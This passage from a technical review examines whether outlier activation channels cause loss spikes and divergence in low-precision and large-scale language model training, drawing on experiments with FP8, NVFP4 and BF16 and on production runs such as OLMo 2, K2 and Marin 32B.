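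Weight decay held down massive activations in the controlled runs described earlier, but here it helps align the weights that produce outliers. Weaker decay would not necessarily solve the problem, because it also lets the weight vectors grow longer.

### Changing the activation function

If SwiGLU's rapid growth causes the failures, a function that grows more slowly should prevent them. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PowLU*, tested this on large mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward blocks. With SwiGLU in FP8, loss spikes began after about 76,200 steps, while a BF16 run with SwiGLU stayed stable. Their replacement, PowLU, removed the spikes in FP8. When both dot products equal a positive number $x$, its output is

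$$x^{\,1+3/(\sqrt x+1)}\,\sigma(x)$$

At $x=10$, SwiGLU gives about 100 and PowLU about 53. At $x=100$, SwiGLU gives 10,000 and PowLU 351. Replacing SwiGLU with PowLU raised a small model's loss only slightly, from 1.910 to 1.912.

The same experiment also tested SwiGLU with hard limits on its inputs, which only delayed the instability until about step 77,000. The simplest outlier explanation does not easily account for this, because the limits directly bound the output. Jiang and colleagues also switched activation functions partway through training, which disturbed the loss and changed the gradients. Their result supports the idea that SwiGLU makes FP8 training less stable, but it identifies the cause less precisely than the result of keeping one tensor in BF16.

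Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025) challenge the SwiGLU explanation in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* with a long run that did not fail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens using xIELU, an activation function that, like SwiGLU, grows quadratically. They used FP8 for every matrix multiplication inside the transformer blocks, including in attention. The loss stayed smooth, and kurtosis was orders of magnitude lower than in a Llama-style model.

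This shows that quadratic growth alone does not produce harmful outliers. It does not test whether alignment is harmful, because xIELU has no gate, so each unit has only one input weight vector and no second vector for it to align with. The architecture also differs from LLaMA2-7B in other ways, such as normalising the output of each block instead of the input, and normalising queries and keys without learned gains. Alignment may therefore be dangerous in a standard Llama model but unimportant in a design that controls outliers elsewhere in the network.

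### Kurtosis as an early warning

Hernández-Cano and colleagues also tested whether outliers predict divergence. They computed uncentred kurtosis for each token, averaged it over tokens, and tracked it in several places, including the queries, keys and values (QKV). Their printed formula divides by the variance of the squared values, which would make kurtosis fall as outliers grew, so they presumably meant to divide by the square of the mean squared value.

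In healthy runs, QKV kurtosis grew more and more slowly. In a run that failed, it departed from this pattern at about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm began to spike consistently at 12 billion tokens, and the loss clearly diverged at about 15 billion. The change in kurtosis was therefore an early sign of failure, appearing about 12 billion tokens before the loss diverged.

The detailed timeline comes from one failed run and one successful run, which are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show that outliers caused the failure, because growing query and key weights could have raised the kurtosis and separately damaged training. QKV values are the outputs of the query, key and value matrices, so outliers in them don't necessarily reflect outlier channels in the residual stream.

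Every standard architecture they tested failed when attention also used FP8. The step numbers below follow from the reported batch sizes.

| Architecture | Parameters | Tokens at divergence | Approximate step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 390 million | 0.7 billion | 1,300 |
| Llama 3 | 1.5 billion | 1.1 billion | 1,000 |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 6.6 billion | 3,100 |
| OLMo 2 | 390 million | 3.3 billion | 6,300 |
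| OLMo 2 | 1.5 billion | 15.9 billion | 15,200 |

Hernández-Cano and colleagues observe that larger models diverge later, but they also used larger batches and lower learning rates for those models. The 1.5-billion-parameter Llama model diverged after slightly fewer steps than the smaller one. All of these models diverged much earlier than the run that failed at 220 billion tokens, and the per-unit scaling that had stabilized LLaMA2-7B did not prevent it. FP8 attention therefore seems to introduce a separate cause of divergence.

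Even the low-outlier block that He and colleagues designed failed in this setting. The learned gains in its QK normalisation grew uncontrollably. With the gains frozen, training remained stable until the learning rate began to fall, at about 42 billion tokens, and then diverged as QKV outliers grew in the later layers. Since the learning rate was already falling, a high rate can't have been the immediate trigger. Normalising each block's output prevented this divergence.

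### One channel and the first loss spike

The closest match between an outlier channel and a loss spike comes from *MXNorm*. To save computation, McLean and colleagues estimated each vector's RMS from the largest magnitude in each microscaling block. With $K$ blocks and block maxima $m_k$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rms}}=c\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}m_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{\max_i|x_i|}{\widehat{\mathrm{rms}}}\le\frac{K^{1/p}}{c}$$

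The constant $c$ makes the estimate accurate for normally distributed values. Setting $p=1$ takes the ordinary mean of the maxima, while $p=2$ takes their root-mean-square. The choice makes a large difference to how big an outlier can be after normalisation:

| Method | Limit at width 1,024, blocks of 16 | Limit at width 4,096, blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 32 | 64 |
| MXNorm, $p=1$ | 133 | 300 |
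| MXNorm, $p=2$ | 17 | 27 |

In 8-billion-parameter models trained on 300 billion tokens, the final loss was 2.132 with RMSNorm, 2.126 with $p=2$ and 2.175 with $p=1$. The $p=1$ run tracked the RMSNorm run until its first loss spike and lagged behind it afterwards. At the step where that spike began, the value of one hidden feature, apparently a channel of the residual stream, exploded at every token.

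The timing alone does not show that the channel caused the spike. The loss and the activations at each step come from the same forward pass with the same weights, so a bad weight update just before it could have changed both. A more direct test would be to restart from the previous step, hold that channel at its usual size and check whether the loss still jumps.

In a 250-million-parameter model with settings chosen to provoke instability, MXNorm with $p=1$ reliably produced more spikes than MXNorm with $p=2$ or RMSNorm. McLean and colleagues attribute this to the looser limit of $p=1$ rather than to a poor estimate of the RMS, because the RMS after normalisation stayed close to 1 until the spike.

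A looser limit removes a safeguard that RMSNorm provides. If one channel of size $M$ dominates a vector of width 4,096, the true RMS is $M/64$, but the $p=1$ estimate is only about $M/300$. The normalised vector is then 4.7 times too long, and attention logits between two such tokens can be 22 times too large. An outlier channel could therefore increase the logits even if the query and key weights do not grow.

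This account does not explain why the RMS after normalisation fell below 1 during the smaller model's spike. A single dominant channel would have raised it to about 4, while large values in many blocks at once would lower it, so that spike may have involved more than one channel. Either way, ordinary RMSNorm does not allow this kind of growth.

### Outliers in 4-bit training

Outliers are a more constant problem in 4-bit formats. NVFP4 represents each value with one of eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, and gives each block of 16 values its own scale. If the largest value in a block maps to 6, any value less than about 1/24 of it rounds to zero. In E4M3 the corresponding fraction is about 1/459,000. A fairly modest outlier in NVFP4 can therefore cause the other values in its block to round to zero.

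Dong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining*, tracked outliers in models trained on up to 60 billion tokens. Between steps 400 and 5,400, or roughly 2 to 22 billion tokens, the largest values moved between positions. By step 15,000 they had settled in a few fixed positions, called hot channels, which were found both inside the attention block and in the residual stream. Pythia-410M's leading channels also changed early in training but settled sooner, by 8.4 billion tokens.

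The largest activations were volatile and high at first, then shrank or levelled off. This does not necessarily contradict the rising ratios in Pythia's middle layers, because a max-to-median ratio can rise while the outlier shrinks. The study also calculates kurtosis differently from He and colleagues. It subtracts the mean from the values, then subtracts 3 from the result.

Dong and colleagues found that the two SwiGLU weight matrices became steadily more aligned throughout training. Fishman and colleagues saw a sharp rise in alignment only after 125 billion tokens, more than twice the length of Dong's runs. The two results are compatible because Fishman and colleagues followed a single outlier unit, while Dong and colleagues averaged over a layer. Average alignment can rise gradually even if individual units align suddenly.

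To reduce the damage, they correct the rounding error in the hot channels. Let $\Delta W$ and $\Delta X$ be the rounding errors in the weights and activations. The error in their product is then

$$W^{\top}\Delta X+\Delta W^{\top}X+\Delta W^{\top}\Delta X$$

For the selected channels, the correction removes the first two error terms. If rounding makes both factors 5% too large, the error in their product falls from about 10% to 0.25%. The method selects the channels with the largest rounding errors, not necessarily those with the largest activations.

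In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, the full recipe reduced the loss gap between NVFP4 and BF16 from 0.94% to 0.59%. The recipe also kept some sensitive attention matrices in BF16, so the correction doesn't account for the whole improvement. The uncorrected model still reached a loss of 2.189, compared with 2.169 in BF16, so outliers raised its loss slightly but did not make it diverge. Dong and colleagues describe their evidence about the sources of outliers as largely correlational.

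### Divergence without any outlier

Low-precision training can also fail because values are too similar. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) trained nearly a thousand language models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. The BF16 runs converged, but many larger and longer runs in 8-bit and 6-bit microscaling formats diverged and never recovered. All the models used GELU, which does not grow quadratically as SwiGLU does, so SwiGLU did not cause the divergence.

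Su and colleagues trace much of the problem to the learned gains in the normalisation layers, which often become nearly equal during training. In one block, for example, the gains are 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. Because the format's scale is a power of two, all five fall just above the largest E4M3 value once scaled. Each is therefore clipped to 0.875, which removes the differences between them and makes every gain slightly too small.

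Clipping explains only part of the divergence. In a small artificial model, doubling the scale to prevent clipping did not prevent divergence. Rounding may be the reason, because E4M3 is so coarse in this range that all five gains in the example would round to 0.875 even without clipping. Keeping the gains in higher precision delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, which suggests that rounding in the activations is another cause.

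The same model's loss diverged at about step 5,090. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. By then, the weights had already changed in a way that more accurate arithmetic could not fix, so rounding errors can do lasting damage while the loss still looks healthy.

### Rounding in the output layer

BF16 training can fail too, as Chen and colleagues found in their study of time-bomb divergence. Here the problem begins in the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary item. For a final vector $h$, the gradient of row $i$ is $(p_i-y_i)h$, where $p_i$ is the predicted probability and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Both sets of numbers sum to one, so the gradients cancel over the vocabulary:

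$$\sum_i(p_i-y_i)\,h=0$$

Plain SGD therefore leaves the average row unchanged. Adam rescales updates by an amount that varies with how common the token is, so they don't cancel. The average row drifts, and the average output logit drifts with it.

This shared shift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but BF16 numbers between 1,024 and 2,048 are 8 apart. For example, logits of 0 and 1 give probabilities of 27% and 73%. If both logits fall by 1,025, they become −1,025 and −1,024, and BF16 rounds both to −1,024. Both probabilities become 50%, and no later step can recover the lost difference.

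To test this, Chen and colleagues varied only the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens. The table shows how many runs failed at each peak learning rate.

| Output layer | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 0 of 5 |
| Mixed BF16 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| True BF16 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

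Output logits also grew in the FP32 runs, but those runs did not fail, so growth led to divergence only in combination with rounding. Three changes also prevented the failures and kept the rounding error small: training the output layer with SGD and momentum while keeping AdamW elsewhere, subtracting the average row after each step, and adding z-loss, a penalty that keeps output logits from drifting far from zero.

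The exact source of the harmful rounding is less certain. Barron and colleagues developed a corrected way of computing the loss function. It prevented failure in mixed BF16 for the length of these runs but only delayed it in true BF16, so rounding in the loss calculation may also contribute. The models were also very small, and they were trained with high learning rates and no weight decay. Weight decay normally delays this kind of divergence.

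Chen and colleagues did not measure outlier channels, and their explanation does not depend on them. Outliers in the last layer could still speed up the drift. The average output logit is the dot product of the average row with $h$, so if a channel is large and has the same sign for most inputs, a small change in that row would shift the average logit a lot. Zeroing the last-layer outliers in these models and measuring the average logit would show how much they contribute.

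### What applies to BF16

The experiments differ in where the large values occur and in whether BF16 avoids the problem:

| Experiment | Values involved | Result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU in FP8 | Very large feed-forward units | Stable |
| MXNorm with $p=1$ | One hidden feature, large at every token | Not tested |
| NVFP4 | Hot channels | Slightly lower loss |
| Microscaling formats | Nearly equal normalisation gains | Stable |
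| Output-layer rounding | Output logits with a large shared offset | Diverges |
| Attention totals in BF16, from Xie and colleagues | Growing query weights and attention logits | Diverges |

MXNorm is the only case that links a probable outlier channel to a loss spike, and it involves an unusual form of normalisation. The failures in BF16 require large logits or growing weights, but nobody has shown that they require outlier channels.

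Outlier channels should do less damage in BF16 because each number has its own exponent, so a large channel does not make the others less precise, and because the format's range is far too wide for any known activation to overflow. The outlier itself is rounded more coarsely. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation is about 2,600, where neighbouring BF16 numbers are 16 apart. If the residual stream is in BF16, adding less than about 8 to that channel may leave it unchanged, but this is an error of only about 0.3% in one channel.

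This weakens Merrill's suggestion that rounding errors from outliers destabilised OLMo 7B 0724, at least if its training used ordinary BF16. The model's normalisation has no learned gains, which could also have made it unstable, whether or not it developed outliers. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, 162-million-parameter models trained at high learning rates had fast loss spikes when RMSNorm had no learned gains. Adding the gains greatly reduced the spikes in all five matched pairs of runs.

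## What the records of large training runs show

Developers' reports describe loss spikes at a scale that controlled experiments rarely reach. The reports usually include measurements of the loss and the gradient norm (the length of the gradient over all the weights), sometimes of the attention logits, and hardly ever of outlier channels. They are therefore better evidence of what stops spikes than of how spikes relate to outliers.

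### OLMo 2's fixes

The OLMo 2 developers set out to fix problems in their previous model, OLMo 7B 0424. Its gradient norm grew slowly during training, and as the norm grew, both the norm and the loss spiked more often. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, the larger gradient spikes often came before loss spikes, and bigger models had more spikes.

Extreme attention logits are an unlikely cause, because OLMo 7B 0424 clipped every entry of its queries and keys at 8. With 128-dimensional heads, no logit could exceed

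$$\frac{128\times8\times8}{\sqrt{128}}\approx724$$

That is below the level of about 1,000 at which large logits began to raise the loss in Wortsman and colleagues' experiments.

To compare possible fixes, the developers defined a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the last 1,000 values. A score of 0.40 means that four steps in every thousand had spikes.

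| Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Remove documents with long runs of repeated phrases | Many gradient spikes disappeared, but the slow growth continued |
| Initialise all weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 | Gradient spike score fell from 0.40 to 0.03, with no loss spikes |
| Use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm without learned gains | No difference |
| Normalise block outputs instead of inputs, and add QK normalisation | Gradient spike score fell from 0.108 to 0.069 |
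| Add z-loss to limit output logits | No separate spike score |
| Lower AdamW's $\epsilon$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-8}$ | Gradient norm settled sooner and stayed lower |
| Stop applying weight decay to embeddings | Spike score fell from 0.16 to 0.092 |

The scores come from separate tests, so they cannot be compared across rows. For the initialisation test, the developers shortened the learning-rate warm-up to provoke spikes quickly.

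The old initialisation gave later layers smaller weights. To see what this did, the developers passed 50 documents through untrained models and compared the average vector $v$ at the first layer with the average $v'$ at the last:

$$g=\frac{1}{n_{\text{layers}}}\ln\frac{\|v'\|}{\|v\|}$$

In a 32-layer model, a $g$ of 0.1 would make the last vector about 25 times as long as the first. The new scheme kept $g$ closer to zero for both activations and gradients. An untrained model has no outlier channels, so the scheme can't have worked by removing them, although it may have changed how they grew later.

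OLMo 2's training became steadier after its developers lowered $\epsilon$ to $10^{-8}$. In He and colleagues' small models, kurtosis rose as $\epsilon$ fell, so this change should have made OLMo 2's outliers larger, if it affected them at all. He and colleagues did not test values below $10^{-6}$, however, so the effect on outliers at $10^{-8}$ is an extrapolation.

The RMSNorm result weakens the idea that missing gains destabilised the earlier OLMo models, at least under these test conditions. The combined change to the normalisation is harder to interpret because the published comparison doesn't separate the effect of moving the normalisation from that of adding QK normalisation, as Raschka points out in *QK-Norm*. The developers found that neither change worked well alone, but they give a score only for the two together.

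Their stability study does not track outlier channels. Merrill measured growing outliers in a different release, OLMo 7B 0724, which has no matching run with the fixes.

### The timing of spikes

If growing outliers made spikes more likely, spikes should become more common as training goes on, other things being equal. *K2-V2* and *K2-Horizon* allow a rough check because they use the same detection rule. For the loss $y_t$ at step $t$, both calculate

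$$z_t=\frac{y_t-m_t}{1.4826\,\mathrm{MAD}_t}$$

Here $m_t$ is the median loss over the preceding 1% of the run, and $\mathrm{MAD}_t$ is the median absolute deviation from that rolling median. The constant makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. A $z_t$ above 5 counts as a spike. *K2-Horizon* groups neighbouring spikes into one episode, which ends when $z_t$ has stayed below 2 for three steps.

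K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on about 12 trillion tokens, had the vast majority of its spikes in the first 40% of training, and they were especially frequent in the first 20%. In the 32-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model, only 52% of spike episodes came in the first 40%. The table gives the results for the whole family, with spike rates calculated from the published counts. The last column shows the largest value one channel can have after normalisation, before any learned gain.

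| Model | Peak learning rate | Episodes per 100,000 steps | Share in first 40% | Rollbacks | Channel limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.0008 | 10.8 | 91% | 3 | 39 |
| 3.7B | 0.0004 | 20.5 | 46% | 1 | 36 |
| 7B | 0.0003 | 36.6 | 43% | 43 | 32 |
| 32B | 0.00015 | 9.1 | 52% | 13 | 36 |
| 36B-A4B | 0.0004 | 2.7 | 67% | 5 | 36 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 0.00014 | 39.5 | 49% | 29 | 78 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 0.00014 | 29.6 | 62% | 11 | 78 |

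The rates cover only the steps that led to the final model. The shares also include spikes on branches that the team abandoned when it went back to an earlier checkpoint.

The 7B model's spikes were close to evenly spread, since an even spread would put 40% of them in the first 40% of the run. The K2 team suspects that the learning rate explains why the timing differed between models. K2-V2 and the 0.9B model used a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate throughout training, while the other K2-Horizon models held it at its peak. This fits the timing, but the 0.9B model also had a smaller vocabulary and much less training text, so comparing it with the others doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate.

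Outliers would be expected to grow during training, but spikes did not become steadily more common in any of these runs. The falling learning rate could have hidden such a trend in K2-V2, but not in the runs with a constant learning rate, although the size of the outliers in those runs is unknown. In contrast, spikes did become more frequent later in OLMo 7B 0424. The timing of spikes therefore varies too much between recipes to identify outliers as a general cause.

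The K2 team worried that RMSNorm's limit of $\sqrt d$ on each channel was too high in wide models, so four of the K2-Horizon models use Grouped RMSNorm, which divides the channels into groups and normalises each group separately. In the 32B model, each group has 1,280 channels, which lowers the limit from about 72 to 36.

The team states that grouping substantially improved stability. Across the family, though, lower limits are not associated with fewer spikes. The 7B model has the lowest limit and one of the highest spike rates. The models also differ in learning rate, depth and architecture, so this doesn't show that grouping failed. Measuring its effect would require comparing runs with and without grouping.

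### What gradients predict

OLMo's gradient spikes might suggest that the gradient norm can help predict loss spikes. The K2 team tested this on the 375-billion-parameter model by estimating the chance that a spike begins at each step, controlling for recent spikes and restarts. Only the gradient norm over the preceding ten steps was a clear predictor. When its logarithm was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a spike were 1.9 times as high in the first phase and 1.8 times as high in the second.

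Measurements from 11 to 100 steps earlier added no detectable information. The team cautions that the late rise may already be part of the spike. The rise would also be a poor warning sign. In the final version of phase 1, an episode began about once every 2,500 steps, and even a rise of three standard deviations would increase that rate to only about once every 370 steps.

Slow growth in the gradient norm is also an unreliable sign of trouble. In K2-V2, the norm rose slowly until about halfway through training, but most spikes came before then.

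One stretch of the 375B run shows that small differences can determine whether the loss spikes. Near step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18, and the monitoring system restored the checkpoint from step 199,500. Five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within the next few steps. The team then restarted from step 196,000, and training passed the same point without a spike.

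If the replay used the same text in the same order, the text and step number were not enough to cause the spike, and small differences in the weights or the optimiser's running averages must also have mattered. An outlier channel that had grown over tens of thousands of steps would probably be about the same size in both versions, so its size alone is unlikely to explain why only one version spiked, though it might have made both more prone to spikes. More spikes followed within the next thousand steps, and getting past one stretch took over forty restarts and another rollback.

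### Adding QK normalisation to Marin 32B

Marin, an open project that publishes its experiments as they happen, had more persistent loss spikes. Its 32-billion-parameter model had the same dimensions as OLMo 2 32B but no QK normalisation. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) dates the start of the persistent spikes to around step 70,000. A smaller number of spikes had appeared earlier, and according to Marin's working log, outside advisers disagreed about whether these mattered.

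The team first tried to limit the damage from each step. Marin's retrospective reports that a spike in the size of Adam's update always came before a spike in the gradient norm, and that loss spikes typically followed large gradients. At about step 56,400, the team cut the maximum gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2. It later clipped unusually large updates and skipped some steps. These measures made the spikes milder but did not stop them, and by step 80,000 the spikes had become unavoidable.

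The team then tried several ways of continuing from the weights at step 80,000:

| Change at step 80,000 | Result |
|---|---|
| Rebuild the optimiser's state | Stable for a few thousand steps, then more spikes |
| Replace AdamW with Muon | Spikes came slightly later, then the loss kept rising |
| Add QK normalisation | Spikes disappeared |

Adding QK normalisation raised the loss at first, but the loss recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps. The team then trained for another 80,000 steps. The other restarts began from the same weights, so this is the strongest evidence from a production run that changing attention can stop loss spikes.

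The experiment is imperfect because the restart with QK normalisation also included a new learning-rate warm-up, and the team had not tuned Muon for this model. The retrospective doesn't report attention logits, so growing logits are a plausible but unestablished cause. Marin's 8B model and a trial 70B model had been stable without QK normalisation, so it isn't necessary in every large model.

The switch also gave Marin the same architecture as Qwen3 32B. Other Qwen3 models have massive activations despite QK normalisation, so Marin may still have had them after the spikes stopped. If so, massive activations were not enough to cause the spikes. Checkpoints from just before and well after the switch would show whether the massive activations persisted.

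### Limiting logits and activations from the start

The developers of Kimi K2, a large open model, intervened directly on attention logits. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) describes reports that the largest logit grew steadily, often almost linearly, until attention became too concentrated and gradients spiked. Logits stayed moderate in the study's own 160-million-parameter model, which had QK normalisation.

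Das and colleagues explain that this kind of growth under Muon motivated QK-Clip, which Kimi K2's developers set to act on logits above 100. That threshold is a precaution, since a model can work normally with much larger logits. Das and colleagues found logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished model that works normally, and 26 to 28 of its heads had logits above 100. These heads had attention sinks, and the large logits came from learned biases added to the queries and keys. Neither paper compares loss spikes in Kimi K2 with and without QK-Clip, so the case is better evidence that the developers feared spikes than that QK-Clip prevented them.

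LongCat-Flash came closer than any of the other projects to acting on outliers. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Meituan, describes a "hidden z-loss", a penalty added during training to suppress massive activations. Meituan trained the 560-billion-parameter model on more than 20 trillion tokens and reported no irrecoverable loss spikes.

That wording rules out divergence but not spikes from which the loss recovered. The developers also balanced the gradients of the router, which assigns tokens to different parts of the model, adjusted the optimiser, and started from a trained model half the size. The run therefore shows that training at this scale can be stable while massive activations are suppressed, but not that the penalty was responsible for the stability.

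### Causes that do not require outlier channels

The OLMo 2 developers found many long sequences of repeated phrases in the batches where spikes occurred. They removed documents in which a phrase of 1 to 13 tokens repeated at least 32 times, and excluded any remaining repetitive sequences from the loss calculation. This made gradient spikes less common. A sequence could cause a spike in a large model but not a small one, and reshuffling the data could prevent the spike.

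In K2-Horizon, too, the data alone did not determine when spikes occurred. Its 7B and 32B models trained on identical batches at every step, but the final 7B run had 403 spike episodes and the 32B run had 100. However, the 7B model also used twice the learning rate.

The data can also cause a jump in the training loss while training is stable. Late in one Marin 32B run, the training loss shifted and stayed at its new level, but the validation loss didn't change. The team traced the shift to a weak shuffling method that had grouped related text together, and a better shuffle removed it.

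**Small embeddings.** The OLMo 2 developers draw on work by Takase and colleagues to explain how small embeddings can be another cause. In the first layers, the input to normalisation is mostly the token's embedding, so halving the embedding roughly doubles the gradient that passes back through the normalisation. OLMo's weight decay multiplied each weight by $1-0.1\eta$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.0003, this would halve a weight in about 23,000 steps if no gradient opposed it.

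Weight decay on embeddings could also explain why outliers and instability appeared together in OLMo 7B 0724. If that release still applied it, the decay would have shrunk typical embedding values, making the remaining large ones stand out more, and also increased the gradients. The outliers would not have caused the larger gradients, because a large channel makes the vector longer, which reduces the gradient.

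**Lag in Adam's running averages.** The constant $\beta_2$ controls how quickly Adam's estimate of recent gradient size changes. The estimate averages over roughly the last 20 steps at $\beta_2=0.95$ and the last 1,000 at 0.999. Suppose a weight's gradient has long been 1, then jumps to 10 and stays there. After ten steps, with the usual momentum of 0.9, the update is 1.1 times its normal size at $\beta_2=0.95$ and 4.9 times at 0.999.

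In *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, Tian and Paquette (2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 25.5 billion tokens and found that changing only $\beta_2$ from 0.95 to 0.999 turned a smooth run into a spiky one. This is cleaner evidence than most production records provide, but it does not show which other quantities changed before a spike.

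Tian and Paquette also trained two models that were prone to loss spikes and differed only in their initial weights. The models' ordinary fluctuations in loss matched because they saw the same data, but their spikes came at different steps. Removing unusual training examples would therefore prevent only some of the spikes.

Tian and Paquette explain this with a simple quadratic model. Random gradients push the weights away from their average path by a vector $r$, which adds to the loss:

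$$\Delta L=\frac12\sum_i\lambda_i r_i^2$$

Each $\lambda_i$ measures how sharply the loss curves in one direction. If the entries of $r$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the standard deviation of $\Delta L$ relative to its mean is

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}$$

With 1,024 equal curvatures, this is 4.4%, because random changes in different directions average out. If the curvature in one direction dominates, it is about 141%, and the loss jumps whenever the weights happen to drift in that direction. In Tian and Paquette's simulations, spikes appeared only when a few directions dominated the data and the learning rate was almost high enough to make training diverge.

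Under this theory, spikes can occur without outlier channels, but such channels could contribute to them. In a real network, the curvatures depend partly on a layer's inputs, and a channel that is large at every token could dominate those inputs. The inputs in the models that spiked had a few unusually dominant directions, but each direction could have been spread over many channels. The theory predicted that the higher $\beta_2$ would produce spikes, but it is incomplete, because some changes in the real model were much larger than the quadratic approximation could explain.

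An earlier Marin model had a problem like the output-layer divergence described in the low-precision experiments. *916 Tootsie Deeper Spoonbill*, a log from that project, records that the loss rose when the learning rate became very low. The team linked the rise to very large weights in the output layer and fixed it by adding z-loss. Since the problem began only at a low learning rate, lowering the rate does not fix every kind of instability.

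### Why large runs rarely isolate a cause

Developers need a working model, so they usually adopt every promising fix at once. OLMo 2's main run combined all the changes in the first table with new training data. Its smoother loss curve shows that the combination worked, but only the smaller tests provide evidence for individual changes. Researchers often provoked spikes deliberately in those tests, so a fix may matter more or less in an ordinary run.

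Repeated runs would separate real effects from luck, but they are very expensive at this scale. *EnergyCal* (2026) makes a controlled comparison in a much shorter experiment. It compares Muon with two modified versions, using three sets of initial weights for each. All nine runs last 10,000 steps and use the same learning rates and weight decay. Because a rolling detector can miss a loss that stays high, the study also reports the maximum training loss and final validation loss.

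Tuning a large run can also change outliers and stability together. The K2 team found in small models that poor choices of the optimiser's averaging timescale made spikes more frequent. For a run of $T$ steps, that timescale is

$$\tau=\frac{1}{\eta\lambda T}$$

where $\lambda$ is again the weight-decay coefficient. Weight decay and the learning rate also affect the size of outliers, so a badly tuned run could have both unusual outliers and more spikes without one causing the other.

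K2-Horizon's 3.7B and 36B-A4B models can partly substitute for repeated runs because they saw the same batches and had the same width, learning rate, weight decay and channel limit. The 3.7B model had 225 spike episodes in its final run, while the 36B-A4B model had 30. The larger model has an attention gate, which reduced both massive activations and loss spikes in other experiments. But it also has more layers, sparse feed-forward blocks and a different way of computing values, so the gate may not be the reason. The K2 team has released checkpoints from both models, so researchers can compare their outliers without another large training run.
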